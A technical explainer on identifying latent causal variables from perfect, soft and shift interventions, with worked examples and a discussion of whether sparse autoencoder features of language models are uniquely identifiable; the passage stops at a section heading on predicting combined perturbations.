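# Identifying latent causal variables from shift interventions, and whether sparse autoencoder features are causal factors of a trained model

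## Latent variables, interventions and what it means to identify a representation

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to recover hidden variables, and the causal relations among them, from measurements that depend on those variables in an unknown way. It combines causal inference, the study of how variables affect one another, with representation learning, which reduces raw data such as images or text to a smaller set of quantities that accounts for the data. In causal inference, researchers have usually named and measured the variables already. In causal representation learning, they have to ask when the data, perhaps including data from experiments, are enough to determine the hidden variables and their causal relations uniquely.

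The same question comes up inside artificial neural networks. At each layer, a language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers called an activation vector. A single number in the vector rarely corresponds to a concept a person can name. Interpretability researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. They then try to name the directions.

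Suppose someone retrains the SAE on the same activations from a different random starting point and gets a different list of features. One list may correctly identify the model's own features while the other doesn't. Or both may be serviceable descriptions of something that has no preferred list, much as a map's grid lines can be drawn at any angle. Even if the two lists agree, both could still be wrong in the same way.

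### A river and two sensors

A small example is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Let Z₁ be the day's rainfall in a valley and Z₂ the level of the river, both as departures from their averages. Rain raises the river. So does water from a dam upstream, whose operator pays no attention to the rain. In equations:

Z₁ = ε₁

Z₂ = aZ₁ + ε₂

The number a is the rise in the river for each unit of rain. The noise variables ε₁ and ε₂ are independent of each other, and each is the part of a variable that its direct causes do not explain. Noise in this sense can include real causes, such as the dam's water. A structural causal model is a set of equations like this, giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own noise variable. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, allow the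 functions to take any form but require that no variable cause itself through any chain of effects.

Suppose next that nobody records the rain or the river level, and the only data come from two sensors on the bank, each of which responds to both. Rain and river level are then latent variables, which means they are unobserved but help generate the observed data. The unknown function f that turns the latent variables Z into the sensor readings X = f(Z) is called the mixing function. In a more realistic case, Z might be the positions of a few objects and X the thousands of pixels in a photograph of them. Theorems in this area usually assume that f is invertible, so that two different states of the valley never produce the same readings. Without that assumption, nobody could recover the state, even with unlimited data.

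### Three ways to change an equation

An intervention changes the equation of one latent variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. Different kinds of intervention change that equation in different ways.

Engineers might close a lock and hold the river at a level they pick at random, whatever the weather. The equation becomes Z₂ = ε₂′, with no trace of rain in it. This is a perfect intervention, or a "hard" one: it cuts the variable off from its causes and gives it a new distribution. They might instead pave the valley, so that rain runs off faster and a takes a new value. That is a soft intervention, which Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2023), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*, define as one that changes how a variable responds to its causes without necessarily removing the response. Or the dam's operator might release a fixed extra amount δ every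 day:

Z₂ = aZ₁ + ε₂ + δ

A shift intervention moves a variable's distribution, given its causes, by a constant and leaves it otherwise unchanged. Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023) class it as a special kind of soft intervention in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*.

For linear models, one equation covers all of these cases. In *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) write the target variable after an intervention as a weighted sum of its causes plus σ(ε + η), where σ scales the noise ε and η shifts its mean. A perfect intervention sets all the weights to zero. Buchholz and colleagues call an intervention that changes only σ or η a pure noise intervention, and a shift is the case where only η changes.

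An intervention still affects the variables downstream. If seeding the clouds adds δ to the rain, the river rises by aδ, because the second equation still holds. The sensors also work as before. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explicitly assume this, since comparing data sets would be of little use if they could differ in arbitrary ways.

### Grades of identifiability

A model is identifiable if no two settings of its parameters produce the same distribution of observations. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate the definition with coins. If θ is a coin's probability of heads, we can estimate θ from enough tosses. But suppose a computer simulates the tosses by drawing a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reporting heads when the number is not negative. Then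 the probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, and infinitely many pairs of μ and σ give the same ratio. This is a property of the model, so neither more tosses nor a better algorithm can tell those pairs apart.

Latent variables never pass this test in its strict form, because the readings don't determine the order of the variables or whether the river is measured in feet or metres. It is more useful to ask how much two models can differ and still fit the same data. There are several common answers, from the strongest to the weakest.

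| Identifiable up to | How the variables of two equally good models can differ | What the data settle about the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | In order and units (and sign, where allowed) | One variable is rainfall and the other is river level |
| Blocks | By any mixing inside a group, but none between groups | With traffic noise as a third variable: traffic is separate, rain and river remain mixed |
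| A linear map | By any invertible linear combination | Two numbers jointly contain rain and river level, but neither number need be either one |
| Nothing useful | By arbitrary bending and blending | At most, how many variables there are |

Zhang and colleagues also leave each variable's zero point undetermined. Von Kügelgen and colleagues put no restriction on the shape of the mixing function, so they can recover each variable only up to its own invertible function, which the mixing function can always undo. Rigid transformations, which rotate or reflect the variables without stretching them, lie between linear maps and permutations.

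The degree of identifiability one needs depends on the purpose. Identifiability up to a linear map is enough to predict the river level, because some weighted sum of the recovered numbers gives the level, whichever version of them one has. It is not enough to conclude that the second number is the river level, or that changing this number, and nothing else, changes the river level.

### Why observation alone falls short

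Take two independent latent variables s₁ and s₂, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

and it depends only on the distance from the origin. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, t₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Since t₁² + t₂² = s₁² + s₂², the new pair has the same density, so t₁ and t₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. If the readings are x = As for some matrix A, they are also x = A′t for another matrix A′. The same holds for any other angle. Hyvärinen and colleagues add that the covariances of n readings supply about n²/2 numbers, too few to determine the n² entries of A.

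The problem arises partly because s₁ and s₂ are Gaussian. If they were uniform, their values would fill a square, and rotating the axes by 45° would turn the square into a diamond. The coordinates of a diamond are not independent, because when one is at its extreme, the other must be zero. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this kind of dependence to recover the latent variables up to permutation and scaling, provided the mixing is linear and the variables are independent and non-Gaussian.

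That approach fails when the mixing is nonlinear. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that infinitely many solutions always exist if the mixing function is unrestricted. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any independent latent variables, infinitely many other models produce the same observations but have latent variables that each depend on all the original ones. This result holds for uniform variables as well as Gaussian ones.

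Restricting the mixing function makes the latent variables partly identifiable. Zhang and colleagues show that if this function is a suitable polynomial, observations alone determine the latent variables, but only up to a linear map.

Causal structure adds another ambiguity. Substituting the first river equation into the second gives a river level of aε₁ + ε₂. The same sensor readings can therefore come from a model whose latent variables are rain and dam water, with no causal arrow between them, and whose mixing function includes the effect of rain on the river. The river level is not a latent variable in this model, which von Kügelgen and colleagues call the "spurious ICA solution".

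A perfect intervention on the river rules out the rival model. When the engineers hold the river at the random level ε₂′, the rival model's "dam water", Z₂ − aZ₁, becomes ε₂′ − aε₁. It now depends on rain, although rain had no influence on it in the rival model. The intervention would have to create a causal link, and the standard definitions only allow an intervention to cut or change existing ones. A pure shift does not rule out the rival model, because it turns ε₂ into ε₂ + δ, which is an ordinary shift in that model too.

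Several theorems build on this contrast. Buchholz and colleagues assume a linear Gaussian causal model behind an arbitrary invertible, differentiable mixing function. One perfect intervention on each latent variable then identifies the variables up to permutation and scaling, even if the intervention targets are unknown. If the interventions are imperfect, the variables are guaranteed to be identified only up to a linear map. Von Kügelgen and colleagues do not assume a linear model. For two variables, they still need only one perfect intervention on each, plus a condition that excludes finely tuned coincidences. For more than two, their theorem requires two different perfect interventions per variable.

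### Activations as sums of directions

The idea that connects all this to language models is the linear representation hypothesis: a model's activations are weighted sums of fixed directions, one for each concept. If h is an activation vector, then

h = b + x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, wᵢ is the direction for concept i, and xᵢ measures how strongly that concept is present. This has the form of a latent variable model. The activation is the observation, the weights xᵢ are the latent variables, and the mixing function is linear. What is new is that there may be far more concepts than dimensions in h, and only a few of them present at any one time.

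Researchers also use the name for other claims. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) separates the additive claim from two others. One is that the same displacement always leads from one word to a related one, as from "king" to "queen". The other is that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to read off a property. A property can be readable this way without being one of the terms that add up to the activations.

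The evidence that models represent concepts as linear directions is mixed and depends on which concepts one tests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear readouts of whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but readouts of whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99 per cent of the time. The survey also covers concepts that do not fit one direction, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, therefore looks false. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues point out that it is very hard to refute.

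SAEs take the additive form for granted and try to find its terms. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, recommend, the network has an encoder and a decoder:

z = TopK(W(h − b))

ĥ = Dz + b

The encoder multiplies the centred activation by a learned matrix W, keeps only the k largest results and sets the rest to zero (TopK). The resulting list of weights for this input, z, is called the code. The columns of the matrix D are the learned directions, which form the dictionary. The decoder adds up the chosen directions, weighted by z, to give the reconstruction ĥ, and training adjusts W, D and b to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. A feature is one direction together with its weight as a function of the input. An older version sets negative weights to zero instead of using TopK, and adds the penalty λ(|z₁| + |z₂| +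 …) to the error. This L1 penalty favours codes with few non-zero weights, but it also shrinks the weights that remain non-zero.

Gao and colleagues trained one of these dictionaries, with 16 million directions, on activations of OpenAI's GPT-4. Even a dictionary this large described the model incompletely. When its reconstruction replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power.

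Sparsity removes the crudest ambiguity in the dictionary. Without it, one could mix the directions with any invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the code and get the same reconstruction. But mixing usually makes a sparse code dense. Yao and colleagues note that a penalty on each weight leaves only changes of order and sign within this family of mixings, but that sparsity does not in general remove every ambiguity.

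A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions east (1, 0), north (0, 1) and north-east (1, 1)/√2. The activation (2, 1) is two units east plus one unit north, but it is also one unit east plus √2 units north-east. Both codes are exact and use two directions, so the TopK objective with k = 2 does not favour either. The L1 penalty favours the second because its weights add up to about 2.41 instead of 3, but this smaller total has no evident bearing on how the model arrived at (2, 1).

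Gao and colleagues mention a more extreme case, in which an SAE with an unlimited dictionary gives every possible activation its own direction. It could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, yet reveal no structure. Low error and high sparsity alone are therefore poor evidence that a dictionary is the right one. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the usual evidence in SAE studies describes a sparse basis for the activations without establishing that it is the only one. Uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries exist, but they require further conditions on the dictionary and the codes.

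### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "identifiable". A representation is statistically identifiable if independent trainings give the same one, and structurally identifiable if they give the one that matches the variables behind the data. Plainer names for these properties are run-to-run and ground-truth identifiability.

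*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines the run-to-run property for SAEs. Suppose two SAEs are trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. The property holds if a single reordering of the features, with changes of sign allowed, brings the two dictionaries within a small distance of each other and does the same for the two codes on practically every input. The requirement on codes is needed because two SAEs can share a dictionary and still describe the same activation differently, as the two codes for (2, 1) show.

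Ground-truth identifiability requires run-to-run identifiability. If every run is within a distance ε of the true variables, after reordering, then any two runs are within 2ε of each other. So two runs that differ by more than 2ε cannot both be within ε of the true variables. One of them still might be, but the training objective gives no way to tell which.

The reverse inference fails, as the river example shows. If the sensors mix rain and river level linearly and the noise variables are not Gaussian, ICA will return the same two variables on every run, up to order and units. Those variables are rain and dam water, which are independent of each other. The runs agree perfectly, but none of them recovers the river level.

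The first property implies the second only under assumptions about how the data were generated. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues prove one such result for autoencoders that reconstruct their data perfectly. The true variables must be independent and non-Gaussian, and both the process that generated the data from them and the network's decoder must roughly preserve distances. Applying ICA to the autoencoder's latent representation then recovers the true variables approximately, up to order and sign. On synthetic images whose true variables are known, this method did about as well as methods designed to recover such variables.

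For language models, nobody has the true list of concepts behind an activation vector, and researchers disagree about whether a single such list exists. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello therefore study the run-to-run property, which anyone can measure by training twice.

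## What is learned by shifting one latent variable at a time

Interventions can sometimes show whether a representation matches the variables behind the data, which retraining cannot do. How much they reveal depends on what they change. A pure shift reveals the noise variables and how the observations respond to each, but not the causal arrows.

### One model, three theorems

Buchholz and colleagues work with d latent variables that follow linear equations with Gaussian noise:

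Z = AZ + Sε

The entry Aⱼₖ is the direct effect of Zₖ on Zⱼ, S is a diagonal matrix containing the size of each variable's noise, and ε₁, …, ε_d are independent standard Gaussians. The causal graph has no cycles, and the mixing function f can be any differentiable, invertible function.

Besides a baseline data set, the researcher has several others, each collected under an intervention on one unknown latent variable. Perfect interventions, soft interventions and shifts are all allowed, as long as none adds a new cause. Every latent variable must be a target at least once. The researcher sees only the population before and after each intervention, never the same individual in both conditions. (Paired data of that kind are a separate subject.)

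Under these assumptions, Buchholz and colleagues prove three theorems, which differ in the interventions they allow.

| Interventions, at least one on each latent variable | What the data determine |
|---|---|
| Any of the kinds above, including pure shifts | The latent variables and the mixing function, up to an invertible linear map |
| Perfect or soft, but none that changes only the noise of a variable with causes | Also the targets, and which variables are upstream of which |
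| Perfect only | The latent variables up to permutation and scaling, the causal graph and its weights, and the size of each shift relative to the noise |

The middle result gives us the causal order of the latent variables but not the full graph. If Z₁ is upstream of Z₂ and Z₂ is upstream of Z₃, we still don't know whether Z₁ also affects Z₃ directly. We also can't recover the individual variables, even if the mixing function is linear.

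The number of interventions can't be reduced much. Recovering the order or the individual variables takes at least d interventions. For recovery up to a linear map, d − 2 are too few, and Buchholz and colleagues leave open whether d − 1 is enough.

### Comparing densities before and after

Some information about the latent variables survives even an arbitrary mixing function f, because f is the same in every data set. The density of an observation x is the density of the latent state z that produced it, multiplied by a factor for how much f stretches or squeezes space there. Dividing the density after an intervention by the density before it cancels this factor, so the ratio at x equals the ratio of the two latent densities at z.

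For Gaussian variables, the logarithm of this ratio is a quadratic function of z. Its shape comes from the precision matrix Θ, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Let bⱼ be row j of S⁻¹(I − A), so that bⱼ·z = εⱼ. Then

Θ = b₁b₁ᵀ + b₂b₂ᵀ + … + b_d b_dᵀ

An intervention on variable t changes only row t, from bₜ to some bₜ′. All the other terms cancel:

Θ′ − Θ = bₜ′bₜ′ᵀ − bₜbₜᵀ

This matrix has rank at most 2, so the quadratic part of the comparison involves at most two linear combinations of the latent variables, however many there are.

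Take the river equations with a = 2:

Z₁ = ε₁

Z₂ = 2Z₁ + ε₂

The second row is b₂ = (−2, 1), because ε₂ = Z₂ − 2Z₁. A perfect intervention on Z₂ that keeps its noise at the same size changes this row to (0, 1), and the difference between the precision matrices has rank 2. An intervention that doubles the noise of Z₁ only rescales the row (1, 0), so the difference has rank 1. Intervening on a variable without causes never gives rank 2, so we can find the interventions on such variables, set those variables aside and look for the next ones in the causal order.

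The same ratios lead to the theorem about linear maps. Suppose two models fit all the data, and let h be the function that translates a latent state of one into the corresponding state of the other. The log ratios must agree, so a quadratic function of z equals a quadratic function of h(z). For the first variable in the causal order, ignoring shifts, h₁(z)² is therefore a quadratic function of z. Buchholz and colleagues show that if a continuous function takes every real value and its square is quadratic, the function must be linear. They substitute this result into the equation for the next variable and continue down the order until all of h is linear.

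The three results depend on the Gaussian assumption. Buchholz and colleagues construct two models with uniform noise, one with an arrow from Z₁ to Z₂ and one without, that produce the same observations at baseline and under a perfect intervention on each variable. A nonlinear map connects their latent variables, so even the weakest result fails. That result can also fail with Gaussian noise if the interventions hold a variable at one exact value. In two dimensions, the latent values under such an intervention lie on a line, and another model can rearrange the latent space away from that line.

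Buchholz and colleagues also turned the density comparison into a learning method. They trained a neural network to distinguish baseline observations from those under each intervention, and built the quadratic form of the log ratio into its last layer. In their nonlinear tests, a random neural network mixed 5 or 10 latent variables into 20 or 100 observed ones. The average correlation between recovered and true variables was between 0.93 and 0.99, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for a variational autoencoder, a standard method that does not use the interventions. On images of two, five or ten balls, whose coordinates were the latent variables, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.94. The graph was harder to recover with ten balls, where the method made 11 edge errors on average, compared with about 37 for an empty graph.

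These tests used perfect interventions, so they provide little evidence about pure shifts. But each intervention also included a shift, because without one, training often failed to find the best solution, even though the theorem guarantees that the variables are identifiable.

### What a pure shift reveals

A pure shift leaves row bₜ as it was, so the two precision matrices are equal and the quadratic terms vanish. Only the change in the mean of one noise variable remains. If the shift adds η to εₜ, the log ratio is

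−½(εₜ − η)² + ½εₜ² = ηεₜ − ½η²

where εₜ is the value of the noise variable behind the observation x. The log ratio is thus a linear function of a single noise variable. With enough data to estimate both densities, we can calculate that variable for every observation. We can also calculate the size of the shift, because the log ratio has variance η² in the baseline data. Only the sign and the label of the noise variable stay open.

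In the example, suppose a shift adds one unit to Z₂ and the two latent variables are observed directly. The log ratio at x is then (x₂ − 2x₁) − ½. The observation (1, 4) has ε₂ = 2, so it is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as common after the shift as before. The observation (1, 2) has the same value of Z₁ but ε₂ = 0, so it becomes less common.

With a shift on every latent variable, we recover all the noise variables, and with them the function g that turns noise into observations:

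X = g(ε), where g(ε) = f((I − A)⁻¹Sε)

We can use this function to predict how any of the shifts changes a given observation. Adding η to εₜ moves the observation from g(ε) to g(ε + ηeₜ), where eₜ is the t-th unit vector. If f is linear, with matrix F, this movement is the same for every observation, and its direction is column t of F(I − A)⁻¹, the total-effect direction of variable t. We can estimate this direction without density ratios by subtracting the baseline mean of X from its mean after the shift.

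The name describes what the inverse matrix contains. Since the arrows form no cycle, (I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + …, and the sum has at most d terms. The term I represents the shifted variable itself, A its direct effects, A² its effects through one intermediate variable, and so on. The observations respond to all of these together, so a shift lets us learn only their sum.

### Why any acyclic graph fits

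Let uᵢ be the vector of noise terms in data set i, including their sizes and any shift. The true latent state is (I − A)⁻¹uᵢ. Now choose any other matrix Ã, provided its arrows also form no cycle, and define a rival model with latent state

Z̃ᵢ = (I − Ã)⁻¹uᵢ

and mixing function

f̃(z) = f((I − A)⁻¹(I − Ã)z)

Putting the rival's latent state into the rival's mixing function gives

f̃(Z̃ᵢ) = f((I − A)⁻¹(I − Ã)(I − Ã)⁻¹uᵢ) = f((I − A)⁻¹uᵢ) = f(Zᵢ)

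The two models therefore produce the same observation for every value of the noise, at baseline and under every shift. The rival mixing function is also allowed, because it applies an invertible linear map and then f, so it is still differentiable and invertible. Since à was arbitrary, the shifts give no information about the graph. Buchholz and colleagues prove this for all pure noise interventions, including those that change the noise's variance. They explain that such interventions act on the noise variables and not on the causal variables.

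A perfect intervention rules out this construction, as it did for the river, because it changes A but not the mixing function. Pure shifts never change A, so a single mixing function can absorb the arrows in A.

In the two-variable example, suppose the observations X equal the latent variables (Z₁, Z₂), although the researcher does not know this. A shift of size δ in Z₁ moves the mean of X by δ(1, 2), because Z₂ rises twice as much as Z₁. A shift of the same size in Z₂ moves the mean by δ(0, 1). At least three models account for both changes in the mean.

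| Arrow | Latent variables | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| First to second (true) | Z₁ = ε₁, Z₂ = 2Z₁ + ε₂ | X = Z₁(1, 0) + Z₂(0, 1) |
| None | W₁ = ε₁, W₂ = ε₂ | X = W₁(1, 2) + W₂(0, 1) |
| Second to first | V₂ = ε₂, V₁ = ½V₂ + ε₁ | X = V₁(1, 2) + V₂(−½, 0) |

In every row, X₁ = ε₁ and X₂ = 2ε₁ + ε₂. The model without an arrow is the spurious ICA solution described earlier, and its mixing columns are the total-effect directions. In the model with the reversed arrow, a shift of δ in V₂ also raises V₁ by δ/2. The observations therefore move by ½δ(1, 2) + δ(−½, 0) = δ(0, 1), as required.

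All three models predict the same observations and the same effects of every shift, but they predict different effects of holding the second variable fixed. In the true model, fixing it would stop X₂ from responding to ε₁, whereas in the model without an arrow, fixing W₂ would leave that response unchanged.

### Mixing functions that cannot absorb an arrow

The construction requires that whenever a mixing function f is allowed, f̃ is allowed too. The class of all invertible functions meets this requirement, as does the class of all invertible matrices. A decoder matrix with freely learned columns, like the one in an SAE, can also represent the absorbed effects, unless sparsity or some other condition rules out f̃.

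We can identify the true model in the example if we know that each sensor reads exactly one latent variable. The mixing matrix must then be diagonal, and only the true model in the table has a diagonal one. With that matrix known, we can get the arrow and its weight of 2 from the total-effect directions.

Limiting the mixing function f to polynomials also helps, but only partly. Zhang and colleagues assume that f is a polynomial of full row rank, which means roughly that each product of latent variables up to the polynomial's degree adds an independent direction to the observations. Replacing the latent variables with linear combinations of them gives another polynomial of this kind, so the mixing function can still absorb linear causal effects. They give an example much like the one with the reversed arrow above, with two Gaussian variables and a shift on each.

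Nonlinear effects are different from linear ones. Suppose Z₂ = βZ₁² + ε₂, and we observe both variables directly. A model without the arrow from Z₁ to Z₂ would need the mixing function (ε₁, βε₁² + ε₂), which is a polynomial of degree two. Such a function needs at least five observed dimensions to have full row rank, one for each of the terms ε₁, ε₂, ε₁², ε₁ε₂ and ε₂². We observe only two, so the full-rank requirement excludes this model.

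To recover causal relations from soft interventions, Zhang and colleagues add a condition called linear interventional faithfulness. If Zᵢ affects its child Zⱼ only directly, an intervention on Zᵢ must change the distribution of Zⱼ, and also the distribution of Zⱼ plus any linear combination of Zᵢ and the other variables that are not downstream of Zᵢ. Linear causal models violate this condition whenever the intervention's target affects any other variable. In the example, Z₂ − 2Z₁ equals ε₂, so intervening on Z₁ does not change its distribution.

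The quadratic model satisfies the condition if the intervention changes the variance of Z₁, which is the case that Zhang and colleagues work through. A shift is less reliable. Let Z₁ be Gaussian with mean zero, and shift it by a. Then

Z₂ − βaZ₁ = β(Z₁ − a/2)² − βa²/4 + ε₂

The shift moves the mean of Z₁ − a/2 from −a/2 to a/2, and (Z₁ − a/2)² has the same distribution before and after. So the combination on the left does not change, and the condition fails. The theorem then no longer guarantees that the arrow is identifiable, though it may still be. If the effect is cubic instead of quadratic, the condition holds for shifts too, because the only combination whose mean stays the same has a different variance after the shift.

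When the condition holds for every intervention, Zhang and colleagues recover which variables are upstream of which. They need a further assumption to tell direct effects from indirect ones. In one of their examples, Z₁ affects both Z₂ and Z₃, and Z₃ depends on (Z₁ + Z₂)². If we replace Z₂ with Z₁ + Z₂, the direct arrow from Z₁ to Z₃ disappears. The further assumption rules out coincidences like this.

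Even when we know the whole graph, the individual variables remain ambiguous. If Z₁ is a cause of Z₂, we can always replace Z₂ with Z₂ + Z₁, because a soft intervention on the original variable is also a soft intervention on the new one. So with polynomial mixing and nonlinear effects, we can recover the correct arrows between the variables, but we know each variable only up to terms added from its causes.

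Data from single shifts are enough for some predictions. Zhang and colleagues tested a neural-network version of their method on 8,907 untreated cells and 99,590 cells in which researchers had activated one or two of 105 genes. They modelled each activation as a shift and trained only on untreated cells and cells with a single activated gene. For the 112 pairs of genes, the predictions reached an average R² of 0.98 across all measured genes and 0.88 across the 20 genes that responded most. But for some pairs, the model generated the wrong subpopulation of cells.

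This accuracy is weak evidence for the learned graph. If the noise enters additively and the interventions are pure shifts, all the rival models above make the same predictions for combined shifts too, because they agree for every value of the noise. Zhang and colleagues have some separate evidence for the arrows, since those they found from DUSP9 to MAPK1 and to ETS2 after grouping the genes match earlier experimental findings.

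### Changes that remove a causal effect

Without a restriction on the mixing function, nonlinear effects can disappear as easily as linear ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Latent Additive Noise Models*, study variables of the form

Zᵢ = gᵢ(causes of Zᵢ) + εᵢ

where the function gᵢ can change from one data set to another. They ask which changes make the latent variables identifiable. Suppose the effect of Z₁ on Z₂ has one part that changes and another part, m(Z₁), that never does. Define Z₂′ = Z₂ − m(Z₁), and let the mixing function add m(Z₁) back. The observations are the same, but the constant part of the effect is no longer in the causal model. Under a pure shift, the entire effect is constant, so all of it can go.

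Liu and colleagues propose the condition that, for each variable, there is some data set in which none of its causes influences it. Together with assumptions about the noise, this identifies the variable up to scale and an added constant. If the condition fails for a variable, that variable is unidentifiable, but others may still be identifiable, including variables that it causes. They compare the condition to a perfect intervention, except that nobody has to know which variable the intervention targets. Their examples include drugs that block the interaction between two proteins, and gene editing that switches a gene off.

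A change in the strength of an effect is therefore not enough. Suppose the weight of Z₁ in the equation for Z₂ goes from 2 at baseline to 3 in a second data set. If we replace Z₂ by Z₂ − 3Z₁, the weights become −1 and 0, and the second data set looks like it came from a perfect intervention. The new model satisfies the condition and the true model does not, but both give the same observations, so we cannot tell from the data alone whether the condition holds. We need outside knowledge, for example that a drug blocks the interaction completely.

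Liu and colleagues describe each noise distribution by two parameters and require both to vary sufficiently across at least 2d + 1 data sets. Shifts of Gaussian noise do not meet this requirement because they change the mean but not the variance. The density ratio for a shift still recovers Gaussian noise variables, even if the causal effects are nonlinear, but we cannot tell from it which effects belong to the causal model and which to the mixing.

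### Feedback loops

So far the arrows have formed no cycles, but in a market, price affects demand and demand affects price. Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, extend the question to systems with such loops, observed at equilibrium. For linear systems, the equations look the same as before. The latent state is (I − A)⁻¹u, where u is the vector of noise terms, and an unknown matrix H maps it to the observations. The matrix A can now describe cycles, as long as no variable affects itself directly and the feedback dies down.

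Dadgostari and Nazemi prove that shifts cannot determine A if there are at least two latent variables and the researcher knows neither H nor which arrows are absent. Even if we know the exact size of every shift, we learn only the product

M = H(I − A)⁻¹

whose columns are the total-effect directions. For any other permitted matrix A′, the mixing matrix H′ = M(I − A′) gives the same product and so the same response to every shift. This is the absorption argument again, but now the rivals include loops. The two-variable example gains models such as

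W₁ = ½W₂ + ε₁

W₂ = ½W₁ + ε₂

with X₁ = W₁ − ½W₂ and X₂ = 1.5W₁. Solving these equations gives X₁ = ε₁ and X₂ = 2ε₁ + ε₂ once more, although each latent variable now affects the other.

If the noise is non-Gaussian, ICA can separate the noise variables without any intervention, but we still don't know how to divide M between H and A. Dadgostari and Nazemi show that this ambiguity exists for every noise distribution they allow. It can shrink or disappear if we know the sensors or which arrows are absent. For instance, if we know the sensors read the latent variables directly, H is the identity matrix and A = I − M⁻¹.

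Shifts become much more informative when combined with perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes. If we measure the total-effect directions before and after the cut, the difference is what the incoming arrows contributed. In the example, a unit shift in Z₁ moves the observations by (1, 2). After we cut Z₂ off from Z₁, the same shift moves them by (1, 0), so the arrow from Z₁ to Z₂ contributed (0, 2).

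If we know nothing about which arrows are absent, this method generally requires a perfect intervention on each of the d variables. We can skip the intervention on one variable only if that variable directly affects all the others, as Z₁ does in the example. If we know the pattern of arrows in advance, we may need fewer interventions. For three variables known to form a one-way loop, a single perfect intervention is enough.

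## Shifts that move several latent variables at once

Real interventions rarely shift only one latent variable. A drug can act on several processes in a cell, and two hospitals can differ in the age, income and health of their patients. Suppose we have data from a baseline population and several others, and that the latent variables in population e are shifted from the baseline by an unknown vector cₑ. This vector includes any downstream effects, and any number of its entries may be non-zero.

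If the mixing is linear, with X = FZ, the mean of X in population e differs from the baseline mean by Fcₑ. This difference lies along a variable's total-effect direction when only that variable's equation shifts, but is an unknown linear combination of such directions when several equations shift. With enough different shifts, the differences still span the whole space in which the latent variables can move the observations. But they do not determine the axes of that space, because for any invertible matrix L, the mixing matrix FL⁻¹ and the shifts Lcₑ give the same differences.

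Take two latent variables that are independent standard Gaussians at baseline, and two other populations with shifts (2, 1) and (1, 3). Now rotate the axes:

W₁ = 0.6Z₁ + 0.8Z₂

W₂ = −0.8Z₁ + 0.6Z₂

At baseline, W₁ and W₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. Their shifts are (2, −1) and (3, 1), and a mixing function that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same data. The shifts have the same lengths, √5 and √10, and the same 45-degree angle between them in both descriptions, but the amounts by which each variable moved differ.

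### The additive latent shift assumption

The same ambiguity remains when the mixing is nonlinear, and under suitable conditions it is the only one. This is a result of von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption*. Their model is

X = f(Z + Wa)

where Z is the unperturbed latent state and a is a known list of the perturbations applied, such as which genes an experimenter switched off. Each column of the unknown matrix W is the latent shift that one perturbation causes, and the shifts of combined perturbations add up.

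The theorem assumes that the number d of latent variables is known, that Z is Gaussian, that f is invertible, and that both f and its inverse are twice differentiable. The shifts, measured relative to a reference population, must also span the latent space, which requires at least d populations besides the reference. Under these assumptions, the latent variables of any two models that fit all the data differ only by an orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection).

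We can see why from the density ratios used for single shifts. If Z has unit covariance and the reference population has mean zero, the log ratio between population e and the reference is

cₑ·z − ½‖cₑ‖²

So each population gives us a weighted sum of the latent variables instead of a single noise variable. The d independent shifts give us d different sums, but not the weights needed to separate the latent variables. A rival model must give the same sums, so its latent variables are linear functions of the original ones. The unit covariance restricts these functions to rotations and reflections.

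The result is a little weaker than this suggests. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that unit covariance is only a convention, because the mixing function can absorb any other covariance matrix. If the true variables are correlated, as rain and river level are, the learned variables can differ from them by a general linear map.

Shifts in a linear causal model are a special case of this framework, even if the model has feedback loops. In a nonlinear causal model, a shift in one variable can move another by different amounts in different individuals, which violates the additive assumption for the causal variables. The noise variables still move by a fixed amount, so the theorem can apply to them instead.

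### Predicting combinations of perturbations

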